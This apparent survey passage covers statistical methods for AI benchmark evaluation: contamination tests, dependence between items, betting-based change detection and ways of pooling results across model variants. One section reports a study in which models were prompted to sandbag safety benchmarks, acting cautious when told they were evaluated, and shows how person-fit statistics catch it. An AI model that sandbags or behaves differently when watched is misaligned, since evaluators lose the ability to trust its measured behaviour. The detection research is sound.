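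The test is sensitive only to the alternative it was designed to detect. If the scores were 60, 66, 70, 67 and 61, six pairs would be in increasing order and the p-value would be 0.41, although the versions seem to have improved and then declined. A test for a peak in the middle might detect this, but the evaluator must choose it before seeing the scores, because someone who has already seen them can always find a test that rejects exchangeability.

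With three versions, even a perfect upward trend has a p-value of 1/6. An evaluator who pooled versions whenever this test failed to reject exchangeability would pool every set of three. A rejection wouldn't identify the cause, because better scaffolds or easier items for the later versions would produce the same trend as better models.

### The order of a published test set

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses a permutation test to look for contamination. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a whole file of test items. If the items are exchangeable and the model has never seen the file, it should give the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the file may have memorised the order of the items, so it may give the published order a much higher probability.

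If $k$ of $m$ shuffled orders are likelier than the published one, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}.$$

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01. To get smaller p-values with less computation, Oren and colleagues cut the file into about 50 blocks. They compared each block's published order with the average for its shuffled orders, then tested whether the average difference was above zero.

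They checked the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text that included ten test sets. They had shuffled each test set first, so its items were certainly exchangeable. The method missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data (p-values from 0.16 to 0.48) and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times (p-values below one in ten billion). In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

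Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions, which is borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

The test's main weakness is that the published order may be informative for other reasons. On 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, the test flagged at least one of two models that could not have seen them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and a model trained only on biomedical literature. Oren and colleagues suspect that these files were never exchangeable. They urge benchmark creators to shuffle their items and announce it, because exchangeability would then hold by design.

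The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it detects only whether the model has memorised the order of the items. It would probably fail to detect training on the items one at a time in random order, or training on paraphrases of them.

Later studies, among them *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024), applied the same test to benchmarks in many languages. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports contamination in every open model it tested except one, at a significance level of 0.001. One of the flagged datasets is XQuAD, which has several questions on each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, almost any language model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, whether or not it was trained on the file. Without a control model that can't have been trained on the data, such a result is weak evidence of contamination.

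### Do answers to different questions move together?

Ali tested for hidden dependence between questions. Suppose a model answers a benchmark 100 times. With fixed weights and prompts, each question has a fixed success rate, so shuffling each question's results separately among the 100 runs should not change the probability of the full set of results. If some questions tend to succeed in the same runs, shuffling would break up that pattern, so this condition fails.

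Ali's test uses the eigenvalues of the questions' correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along common directions. If the questions are independent, every eigenvalue of the true matrix is 1. If $n$ questions all have correlation $\kappa$ with one another, the largest is $1+(n-1)\kappa$, so many weak correlations add up to one large eigenvalue. Chance also spreads out the observed eigenvalues. For large tables of independent results, they stay below about

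$$\lambda_+=\left(1+\sqrt{\gamma}\right)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of questions divided by the number of run-throughs. In one run, Llama-3-8B had 173 questions that it neither nearly always passed nor nearly always failed. With 100 run-throughs, the limit was 5.36 and the largest observed eigenvalue was 4.97.

Ali carried out twelve such runs with small models on MMLU and two other benchmarks, using a separate random seed for every answer. None had an eigenvalue above the limit. Dependence appeared in all three runs in which the questions shared something:

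| Model | Shared within each run-through | Limit | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random seed | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Worked examples in the prompt | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 6.89 | 11.31 |

A shared seed gives every question the same random numbers. If those numbers favour the letter B in one run, the model does better on questions whose answer is B and worse on the others. The gains and losses nearly cancel in the total score, so an evaluator who checked only whether the totals varied too much would have missed the problem. But Llama-3-8B, which tended to copy the answer letters of the worked examples, did have totals that varied too much.

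The test found no dependence in the other twelve runs, but it could have missed small clusters. In simulations, Ali gave nine questions a shared cause with a latent correlation of 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between pass-or-fail results. The test detected the cluster in 11–12% of simulations with 173 questions and 23–24% of those with 43. It gave false alarms in 5–8% of simulations with no cluster. If the questions have equal variances, such a cluster would raise the variance of the total over 173 questions by only about 4%, but it would raise the variance of a subscore on those nine questions by about 80%.

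### Structure across 24 models

Ali also gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 AI models. Differences in ability make questions correlate across models, so Ali compared the results with simulations from three item response models that give each AI model one ability. The second-largest eigenvalue was 49.9, higher than in 99% of simulations from each of the three.

To find the cause, Ali moved the answer options to different letters. The pattern followed the letter of the correct answer (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). It depended largely on Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. Without Llama-3.2-1B, the eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range of one of the single-ability models, though some smaller structure remained. Removing any other single language model left the eigenvalue above 47.

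Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference would do this on average at most once in 256 questions. The remaining excess was marginal, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 against two single-ability statistical models. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related models, regardless of which one, but never when Ali removed five other models at random.

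Later analyses traced the excess mainly to two pairs of near-duplicates, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also brought the p-values just above 5% (0.059 and 0.089), and dropping the 217 questions with an unreadable reply raised them to 0.23 and 0.12, so the evidence is fragile. The test could also have missed a real second ability, since in simulations it detected a second ability half as strong as the first in only about a fifth of cases.

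A model's preference for a particular answer letter doesn't violate separate exchangeability, because the preference can be a trait of the model and the correct letter a trait of the item. Near-duplicates are a greater concern for an evaluator who wants to treat models as exchangeable.

### Answer patterns that don't suit the ability

A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones may have an ordinary total score. *Person-fit statistics*, which come from educational testing, measure how improbable such a pattern is for a model with that estimated ability.

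Suppose a model of a certain ability should pass four items with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Passing only the two easiest has probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.40. Passing only the two hardest has probability 0.0009, although the total score is the same. A common statistic, $l_z$, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. The first pattern has an $l_z$ of 0.9 and the second has −4.8.

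In their study of safety benchmarks, Rivera and colleagues used $l_z$ to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately changes its performance during an evaluation. To make models look safer than they were, the researchers told them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They flagged any run with an $l_z$ below −0.87, a threshold that also flags 10% of 171 genuine models.

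| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category of harm | 31 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |
| Every request | 31 | 35% |

Uniform caution is hard to detect this way because it resembles the behaviour of a stricter model. Rivera and colleagues therefore also compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate of its ability. This second test caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two tests together caught 94–97% of runs of each kind. Together, they must also flag at least 10% of genuine models, so if five models in 100 were sandbagging, most of the flagged models would be genuine. Models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch than models prompted to do so.

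Rivera and colleagues used a third test to detect changes in hosted models. It compares a model's answers with its earlier answers, item by item, which can reveal a substitute with the same ability. They collected new answers from 16 endpoints and correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models to their earlier answers. One endpoint's answers differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling. Against that baseline, the model seems to have changed, but the typical endpoint's answers differed on 25% of TruthfulQA items across repeated collections, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

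### Testing by betting

An evaluator who monitors an endpoint will want to check the results as they arrive, but repeating an ordinary 5% test after every result would eventually produce far more than 5% false alarms. Tests based on betting avoid this. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against exchangeability in a game that is fair if exchangeability holds. If it does hold, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check at any time and reject exchangeability if the wealth has reached $20. Statisticians call the record of the gambler's wealth a *test martingale*.

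The obvious game, betting on the next result, fails. Suppose a $1 bet pays $f_1$ after a pass and $f_0$ after a failure. To be fair for every possible success rate $\theta$, it must satisfy

$$\theta f_1+(1-\theta)f_0=1\quad\text{for all }\theta,$$

which forces both payments to be $1. The gambler can never win anything. Ramdas and colleagues prove that even games that may favour the house don't help.

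Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, avoid this problem by revealing results two at a time. The gambler learns that the next pair contains one pass and one failure, then bets on which came first. Under exchangeability, the two orders are equally likely whatever the success rate. Suppose instead that each run repeats the previous result with probability 0.9, and the last run passed. Pass then failure has relative probability 0.9 × 0.1, and failure then pass has 0.1 × 0.1, so the gambler should bet nine to one on the pass coming first. A gambler who knew these probabilities would typically need about 160 results to reach $20, and one who had to learn them from earlier results would need more.

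Saha and Ramdas prove that, for a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth grows exponentially if and only if the chance of a pass depends on the previous result. But the method can't detect a single jump in the success rate that falls between two pairs, because both orders within each pair are equally likely before and after the jump.

Ramdas and colleagues take a different approach for passes and failures. Their measure of evidence is

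$$R_t=\frac{\text{average probability of the results over many Markov chains}}{\text{highest probability of the results under any constant success rate}}.$$

The results are at least as likely under the best-fitting success rate as under the true one, so $R_t$ never exceeds the wealth from a fair game against the true rate. The limit of 1 in 20 therefore holds for every iid sequence. By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable sequence is a mixture of iid sequences, so the limit holds for exchangeable sequences too.

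If the long-run frequencies converge, $R_t$ grows exponentially when passes are more or less common after a pass than after a failure. It does not detect a sequence that endlessly repeats two passes and two failures, because a pass follows half of the passes and half of the failures.

$R_t$ can detect a single jump in the pass rate. In a simulation, Ramdas and colleagues raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.4 after 5,000 results, and by 10,000 results $R_t$ had passed $10^{20}$. This works because most passes occur after the jump, when the next result is also more likely to be a pass. Over the whole sequence, passes follow 34% of passes but only 22% of failures. But if the new rate continues for long enough, the early results lose their influence and $R_t$ falls back towards zero. An adjusted version keeps most of the peak value, with a modest loss of evidence.

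No test is certain to detect a single jump. If the jump comes after only two results, there is too little evidence of what the model was like before.

### Conformal martingales

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews a method that works for results of any kind, including grades, times and texts. The evaluator chooses a measure of how strange each result is compared with all the results so far. The p-value for a new result is roughly the share of results that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. For example, suppose that longer completion times count as stranger. If an agent takes longer on a task than on any of the previous 19, the p-value is a random number between 0 and 0.05. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets against this, and the gambler's wealth is called a *conformal martingale*.

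One simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1.5-p$. A p-value of 0.02 raises it by 48%, and one of 0.98 lowers it by 48%. Even if every p-value were tiny, the gambler would need at least eight results to turn $1 into $20.

The guarantee against false alarms holds whatever measure the evaluator chooses, but the ability to detect a change depends on that choice. If a provider's update makes an agent less accurate but no slower, a measure based on completion times will miss it. Saha and Ramdas noted in 2023 that nobody had proved that conformal martingales eventually detect any particular class of departures from exchangeability. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) likewise cites experiments as the evidence for their power. Ramdas and colleagues nevertheless consider the method especially promising for detecting sudden changes.

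| Test | Kinds of result | When the evidence grows | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise betting | Any | The gambler can predict the order within pairs | One jump between pairs |
| Ramdas and colleagues' ratio | Passes and failures, or a few categories | The chance of a pass depends on the previous result | Two passes, two failures, repeated |
| Conformal martingale | Any | New results rank as unusually strange or unusually ordinary | A change that the strangeness measure ignores |

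If a change comes late, the gambler may have lost most of the $1 by then and need a long time to recover. Vovk therefore also describes versions that raise an alarm when wealth is many times its lowest earlier level. These react faster to late changes, but they will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, so the evaluator can only limit how often false alarms happen.

None of these methods can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the items. If a benchmark lists its easy items first, the success rate will fall during testing, and the test may reject exchangeability even though the model stays the same. Drawing the items in random order rules out that explanation, so a rejection then points to the model, the grader or the conditions of testing.

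## How can results be pooled when exchangeability fails?

An evaluator who finds that some units are not exchangeable can often still pool their results under a different assumption. Choosing items at random requires almost no judgement about how the items resemble one another, while weighted exchangeability requires the evaluator to know how the units differ. Most other methods fall between these two.

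### Random selection, with help from older models

If an evaluator draws items at random from a benchmark, the draw makes them exchangeable, whatever the items are like. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) apply this survey-sampling approach in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treating the benchmark as a fixed population. The evaluator needs to know only each item's chance of selection, which must not be zero.

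Results from older models can make the sample more informative. Let $y_j$ be the new model's result on item $j$ and $f_j$ a prediction of it, such as the share of older models that solved the item. If the sample $S$ includes item $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, the estimated score on all $N$ items is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1N\sum_{j\in S}\frac{y_j-f_j}{\pi_j}.$$

The first term is the average prediction, which may be badly wrong. The second term estimates that error from the sampled items. Statisticians call this method *augmented inverse probability weighting*, and the bias-corrected estimator that Zhang and colleagues tested is based on it. If every item has the same chance of selection, the estimate is the sample score plus the average prediction for the whole benchmark, minus the average prediction for the sample.

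Suppose a benchmark has 600 easy items and 400 hard ones, and the evaluator tests a new model on 100 random items.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, all items | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| New model, all items (unknown) | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| New model, sample | 63 of 66 | 17 of 34 | 80% |

By chance, the sample has too many easy items. The older models would average 66.2% on it, which is 4.2 points above their average on the full benchmark. Subtracting 4.2 points from the sample score of 80% gives an estimate of 75.8%, which is off by 1.2 points. The uncorrected sample score is off by 3 points, and the older models' full-benchmark average is off by 15.

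The improvement is usually smaller than this. Over many samples from this benchmark, the typical error would be 3.6 points with the correction and 4.0 without it. The evaluator can do slightly better by regressing the new model's results on the predictions and multiplying the correction by the slope. Here the slope is 0.65, which gives an estimate of 77.3% and a typical error of 3.4 points.

The slope matters more when the predictions are poor. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from a random tenth of 9,324 questions. The sample averages had a typical error of 8.2 points. When they used one earlier maths model's answers as predictions, the error rose to 10.6 points without a slope but fell to 8.0 with one. The share of earlier models that solved each question was a better predictor, and it lowered the error to 7.4 points with or without a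 slope.

A weak predictor does harm because subtracting its results adds variance. If two models' results have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, their difference has $2(1-\rho)$ times that variance, so subtracting one from the other reduces variance only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. The maths model's answers had a correlation of only 0.31 with phi-4's.

The estimate is exactly unbiased if the evaluator fixes the predictions before the random draw. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) states this condition for a sequential version. Zhang and colleagues fit their predictions to the sampled results themselves, which can introduce a bias that disappears as the sample grows. A Bayesian extension in *BayesAME* (2026) matched or outperformed their method.

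Methods that rely on random selection fail when the selection is not random. For example, human reviewers of a deployed system often see the conversations that users complained about. To imitate this, Kawano and colleagues used a set of conversations rated by users and sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others. When they analysed the sample as if it were random, the bias remained however large the sample was, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Adding predictions does not solve this, because the prediction errors in the sample are unrepresentative too.

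Random selection also can't justify pooling across variants, because nobody can draw next year's release at random from a list.

### Exchangeable residuals

If the evaluator knows what distinguishes the units, a statistical model can include it and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable. For the latent quality of variant $i$ in family $g$, a simple version is

$$\theta_i=\alpha+\beta x_i+u_g+v_i,$$

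where $x_i$ might be the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The family effects $u_g$ are exchangeable across families, and the residuals $v_i$ are exchangeable across variants. Items within subjects can have the same structure. Fortini and Petrone review the forms of partial exchangeability that justify such regressions.

The five versions in the earlier permutation test scored 61, 64, 63, 68 and 70. Suppose those scores are exact and a sixth version scores 70 on a small test with a standard error of 3 points. An evaluator who considers all six versions exchangeable would shrink the new score down towards the average of 65.2 and estimate 68.3. But the earlier scores rise by about 2.2 points per version, so the trend predicts 71.8 for the sixth. If only the deviations from the trend are exchangeable, the evaluator would adjust the new score up towards that prediction and estimate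 71.2.

Kawano and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of predictors can matter more than the pooling itself. Shrinking phi-4's 34 task scores towards a common average barely improved them. The error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9 when the researchers also grouped the tasks by benchmark and used the earlier models' pass rates to correct each task score and predict where it should lie. Without these methods, the same improvement would have required about 80% more questions.

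Adding more structure does not always improve the estimates. In the study of rated conversations, Kawano and colleagues estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. Grouping the combinations by language model reduced the error when the only predictor was an AI judge's score. When they also used features of the conversations, such as response length, the same grouping raised the error from 1.5 to 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

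The main danger is a missing or misspecified predictor. A straight line fitted to the scores of five versions will overestimate the sixth if progress has slowed. A regression on compute will underestimate a model whose developer has found a more efficient training method, and the new model's residual will not be exchangeable with those of earlier models.

### Covariance that follows the family tree

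Grouping models by family treats all members of a family as equally related. Linguists have the same problem when they group languages by family. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own average ignores the structure inside the family, while *phylogenetic* methods use the family tree and its branch lengths.

For models, the simplest version assumes that each step of development adds an independent random change to latent quality. The covariance between two models is then the total variance of the steps they share:

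$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i,\theta_j)=\sum_{\text{shared steps }k}\sigma_k^2.$$

Suppose base models' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. Fine-tuning shifts a model's score by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, and quantisation shifts it by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. Neither fine-tuning nor quantisation changes the average score. An evaluator learns that fine-tune A scores exactly 5 points above average.

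| Model | Correlation with A | Expected difference from average | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy of A | 0.98 | +5.0 | 1.0 |
| Another fine-tune of A's base | 0.64 | +3.2 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tune of an unrelated base | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

A single family effect would have treated the first two models alike.

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used lineage to predict the results of 2,934 public models. Their method gives each model $u$ a list of numbers $m_u$ and each item $i$ a list $x_i$, and predicts success with probability $\sigma(m_u\cdot x_i)$. During fitting, it adds a penalty proportional to

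$$\frac12\sum_{u,v}A_{uv}\,\lVert m_u-m_v\rVert^2,$$

where $A_{uv}$ is 1 if one model descends directly from the other and 0 otherwise. The penalty keeps parents and children close together. It has the same effect as a normal prior on the difference between them, so it also makes covariance follow lineage.

On 200 test models, the main method's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.579 with the actual scores. Averaging the results of a model's closest relatives gave 0.523, and a neural network that used architecture, model type and size gave 0.256. Among descendants of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.719, 0.367 and 0.460, respectively. That comparison had only 18 test models, so the 95% interval for 0.719 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The neural network also differs from the main method in ways other than lineage, so the gap does not measure the value of lineage alone.

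Fine-tuned and merged models inherit some abilities from their parents more reliably than others. In the Qwen2.5-7B family, the average of a model's relatives' results had a correlation of 0.612 with its own result on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but only 0.175 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a great deal. Refusal of harmful requests may be similar, since a developer can train it away while leaving most of a model's knowledge intact. An evaluator should therefore estimate a separate covariance for each kind of ability. Tamura and colleagues treat every parent-child link as equally strong, although a light fine-tune changes a model much less than a long one.

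The method needs a known family tree. When models' weights are public, *Spanner* (2026) measures lineage distance from them. Other methods need only outputs. PhyloLM, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes it, treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree from differences in how models behave. It generally recovered known developments, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. A tree based on behaviour may still group unrelated models that had similar training data. This would misrepresent their ancestry but could still help predict shared failures.

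### Power priors

An evaluator who can't say how an old version differs from a new one can still limit the influence of the old results. A *power prior* does this by raising the likelihood of the old data $D_0$ to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta\mid D_0,a_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the prior before any data. A power of 0 ignores the old data, and a power of 1 counts them in full, as Bayes@N does. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance* that with a power of $a_0$, $n_0$ old results count as roughly $a_0n_0$ new ones.

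Suppose the old version passed 160 of 200 runs and the new one has passed 12 of 20. With a flat initial prior, the estimate is

$$\frac{1+160a_0+12}{2+200a_0+20}.$$

This gives 0.78 for $a_0=1$, 0.69 for $a_0=0.1$ and 0.59 for $a_0=0$.

The difficulty is choosing $a_0$, a problem that *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) describes as open since the method's introduction. One guide is the drift model from earlier. If the old estimate has standard deviation $s$ and drift has standard deviation $\tau$, the two methods agree for normal data when

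$$a_0=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

With $s=0.02$ and $\tau=0.05$, $a_0$ is 0.14. The formula also shows a problem with using a fixed power. With $a_0=0.1$, 20,000 old runs would count as 2,000 new ones and outweigh any small test of the new version. Drift limits how much old runs can contribute, however many there are, so $a_0$ should fall as their number grows.

With several old versions, the evaluator can give each its own power, as some of the clinical methods in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) do. The evaluator can also put a prior on $a_0$ and estimate it from the data. Pawel, Aust and Held prove that this *normalised* power prior always discounts the old data to some extent. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) notes a further weakness, that neither form of the power prior has a parameter for how similar the old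 and new data are.

### Exchangeable or not?

A fixed power discounts the old data equally whether the new results agree with them or not. A mixture prior can respond to the disagreement. *EXNEX*, short for exchangeability–nonexchangeability, is a model of this kind from clinical trials that test one drug in several groups of patients. Applied to AI variants, it would give each latent quality the prior

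$$\theta_i\sim w_i\,\mathcal N(\mu,\tau^2)+(1-w_i)\,\mathcal N(m_i,s_i^2).$$

With probability $w_i$, variant $i$ belongs to the shared population, whose mean and spread the evaluator learns from all the variants. Otherwise it has a separate, usually vague, prior. Chen and colleagues give the rule for updating the weight in a closely related prior:

$$\tilde w=\frac{w\,P_{\text{shared}}}{w\,P_{\text{shared}}+(1-w)\,P_{\text{separate}}},$$

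where $P_{\text{shared}}$ and $P_{\text{separate}}$ are the probabilities of the new data under the two priors.

In the earlier safety example, a variant that complied with 5 of 20 harmful requests passed the 10% rule because the evaluator used a Beta(1, 99) prior learned from safe variants. Suppose the evaluator instead gives this shared prior 90% of the weight and a flat prior 10%.

| Harmful responses in 20 | Weight on the shared prior | Estimate with shared prior only | Estimate with mixture |
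|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 96% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 40% | 3.3% | 12% |
| 4 | 9% | 4.2% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 5.0% | 27% |

A variant with no harmful responses keeps almost the full benefit of pooling, while one with five gets almost none. The mixture would reject any variant with three or more harmful responses.

The result depends on the starting weight. If the shared prior started with 99% of the weight instead of 90%, it would still have 88% after three harmful responses, and the estimate would be about 5%, so that variant would pass. The result also depends on the separate prior. If that prior is spread over an enormous range, it gives any particular result a very low probability, so the evaluator will keep borrowing despite a serious conflict. Small tests can also miss unsafe variants. An unsafe variant that complies with 5% of requests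 has about a one in three chance of producing no harmful responses in 20, which would raise the weight on borrowing.

Old data may also be partly relevant. Chen and colleagues describe a *latent exchangeability prior* that separates individual old observations that match the new data from those that do not. An evaluator might use it if a provider had silently replaced a model partway through the old runs. However, in a simulation they cite, the benefit disappeared as the number of irrelevant observations grew.

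### Weighted exchangeability

Sometimes the evaluator knows how each unit differs from the others. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, extend the theorem to this case. Results are *weighted exchangeable* if their joint probability has the form

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\lambda_1(x_1)\cdots\lambda_n(x_n)\;g(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

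where $g$ does not change when someone permutes the results and each $\lambda_i$ is a known positive function. If every $\lambda_i$ is constant, this is ordinary exchangeability.

For passes and failures, only the ratio $r_i=\lambda_i(1)/\lambda_i(0)$ matters. Let $p$ be the success rate on an item with $r_i=1$. The theorem gives conditions under which every such infinite sequence is a mixture of sequences in which the results are independent given $p$ and the odds of passing item $i$ are

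$$r_i\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is a Rasch model for one AI system with known item difficulties. If $p$ is 0.5, the system has a 75% chance of passing an item with $r_i=3$.

The mixture exists for every weighted exchangeable sequence of passes and failures if and only if

$$\sum_{i\ge 1}\min\left(r_i,\,\frac{1}{r_i}\right)=\infty.$$

Steffen Lauritzen had already proved this case in 1988. The condition holds if, for example, every $r_i$ lies between 1/10 and 10, because each term is then at least 1/10. It fails if $r_i=2^{-i}$, which halves the odds from each item to the next. Barber and colleagues use these weights to construct a counterexample in which exactly one item passes, and that item is item $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$. The sequence is weighted exchangeable, but results that were independent given $p$ could not guarantee exactly one pass.

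Barber and colleagues also found a necessary and sufficient condition for outcomes with any finite number of values. For outcomes with infinitely many possible values, such as completion times, they found a sufficient condition and a weaker necessary one, but the exact condition is still unknown. *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) gives error bounds for finite sequences.

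Weights are useful when the mix of tasks changes in a known way. Suppose a benchmark is 80% arithmetic and 20% law, while users ask equal numbers of each. A model that scores 90% on arithmetic and 60% on law scores 84% overall on the benchmark. Weighting arithmetic items by 0.5/0.8 and law items by 0.5/0.2 gives 75%, the expected score on the users' questions. This estimate is correct only if the users' law questions are as hard as the benchmark's.

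The theorem takes the weights as given. An evaluator could estimate item difficulties from other models, but the result then depends on the same items being hard for the new model. Estimating each $\lambda_i$ from the result it is supposed to adjust would be circular, because some choice of weights would fit any pattern of passes and failures.

### Leaving out families and later releases

The natural way to check any of these methods is to hide some known results and predict them. Many analysts hide random cells of the response table, but this makes pooling look more accurate than it will be for a new family of models, because cells closely related to the hidden ones usually remain visible.

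Suppose every model in a table has a near-duplicate that gives the same result on 95% of items, and that predictions from unrelated models are right 75% of the time. If the evaluator hides 20% of the cells at random, the duplicate's result is visible for 80% of them. The measured accuracy is then

$$0.8\times95\%+0.2\times75\%=91\%.$$

For a model from a new family, accuracy would be 75%. Hiding all results from a random quarter of the models hardly helps, because three quarters of the hidden models still have a visible duplicate, and the measured accuracy is 90%. Hiding whole families gives the correct figure of 75%.

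The test should match the intended use. Holding out random cells is suitable if the evaluator wants to fill gaps in an existing table whose missing cells are random. To predict another fine-tune of a known base, the evaluator needs to leave out one variant at a time. To predict the next release, the evaluator needs to train only on earlier ones, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did with BenchPress. One kind of test can't replace another, since the regression method of Bowyer and colleagues, for example, did well on new families but badly on stronger models.

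Noise in the hidden results can make a method look worse than it is. In the study of rated conversations, the best method had a typical error of 1.5 points, but an average based on a fifth of the sample would be off by nearly 6. Comparing the method's estimates with that average gives an apparent error of about 6 points. Kawano and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this noise and of the bias from reusing one sample, and their corrected score came close to the true error. An evaluator who leaves out families needs a similar correction if those families had only small tests.

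Evaluators should also treat each family as one unit when computing error bars on a validation result. *Spanner*'s evaluation, for example, resamples its 34 lineages as whole units, because comparisons within a lineage are not independent. An evaluator with 200 models from five families has only five tests of how well a method predicts a new family.
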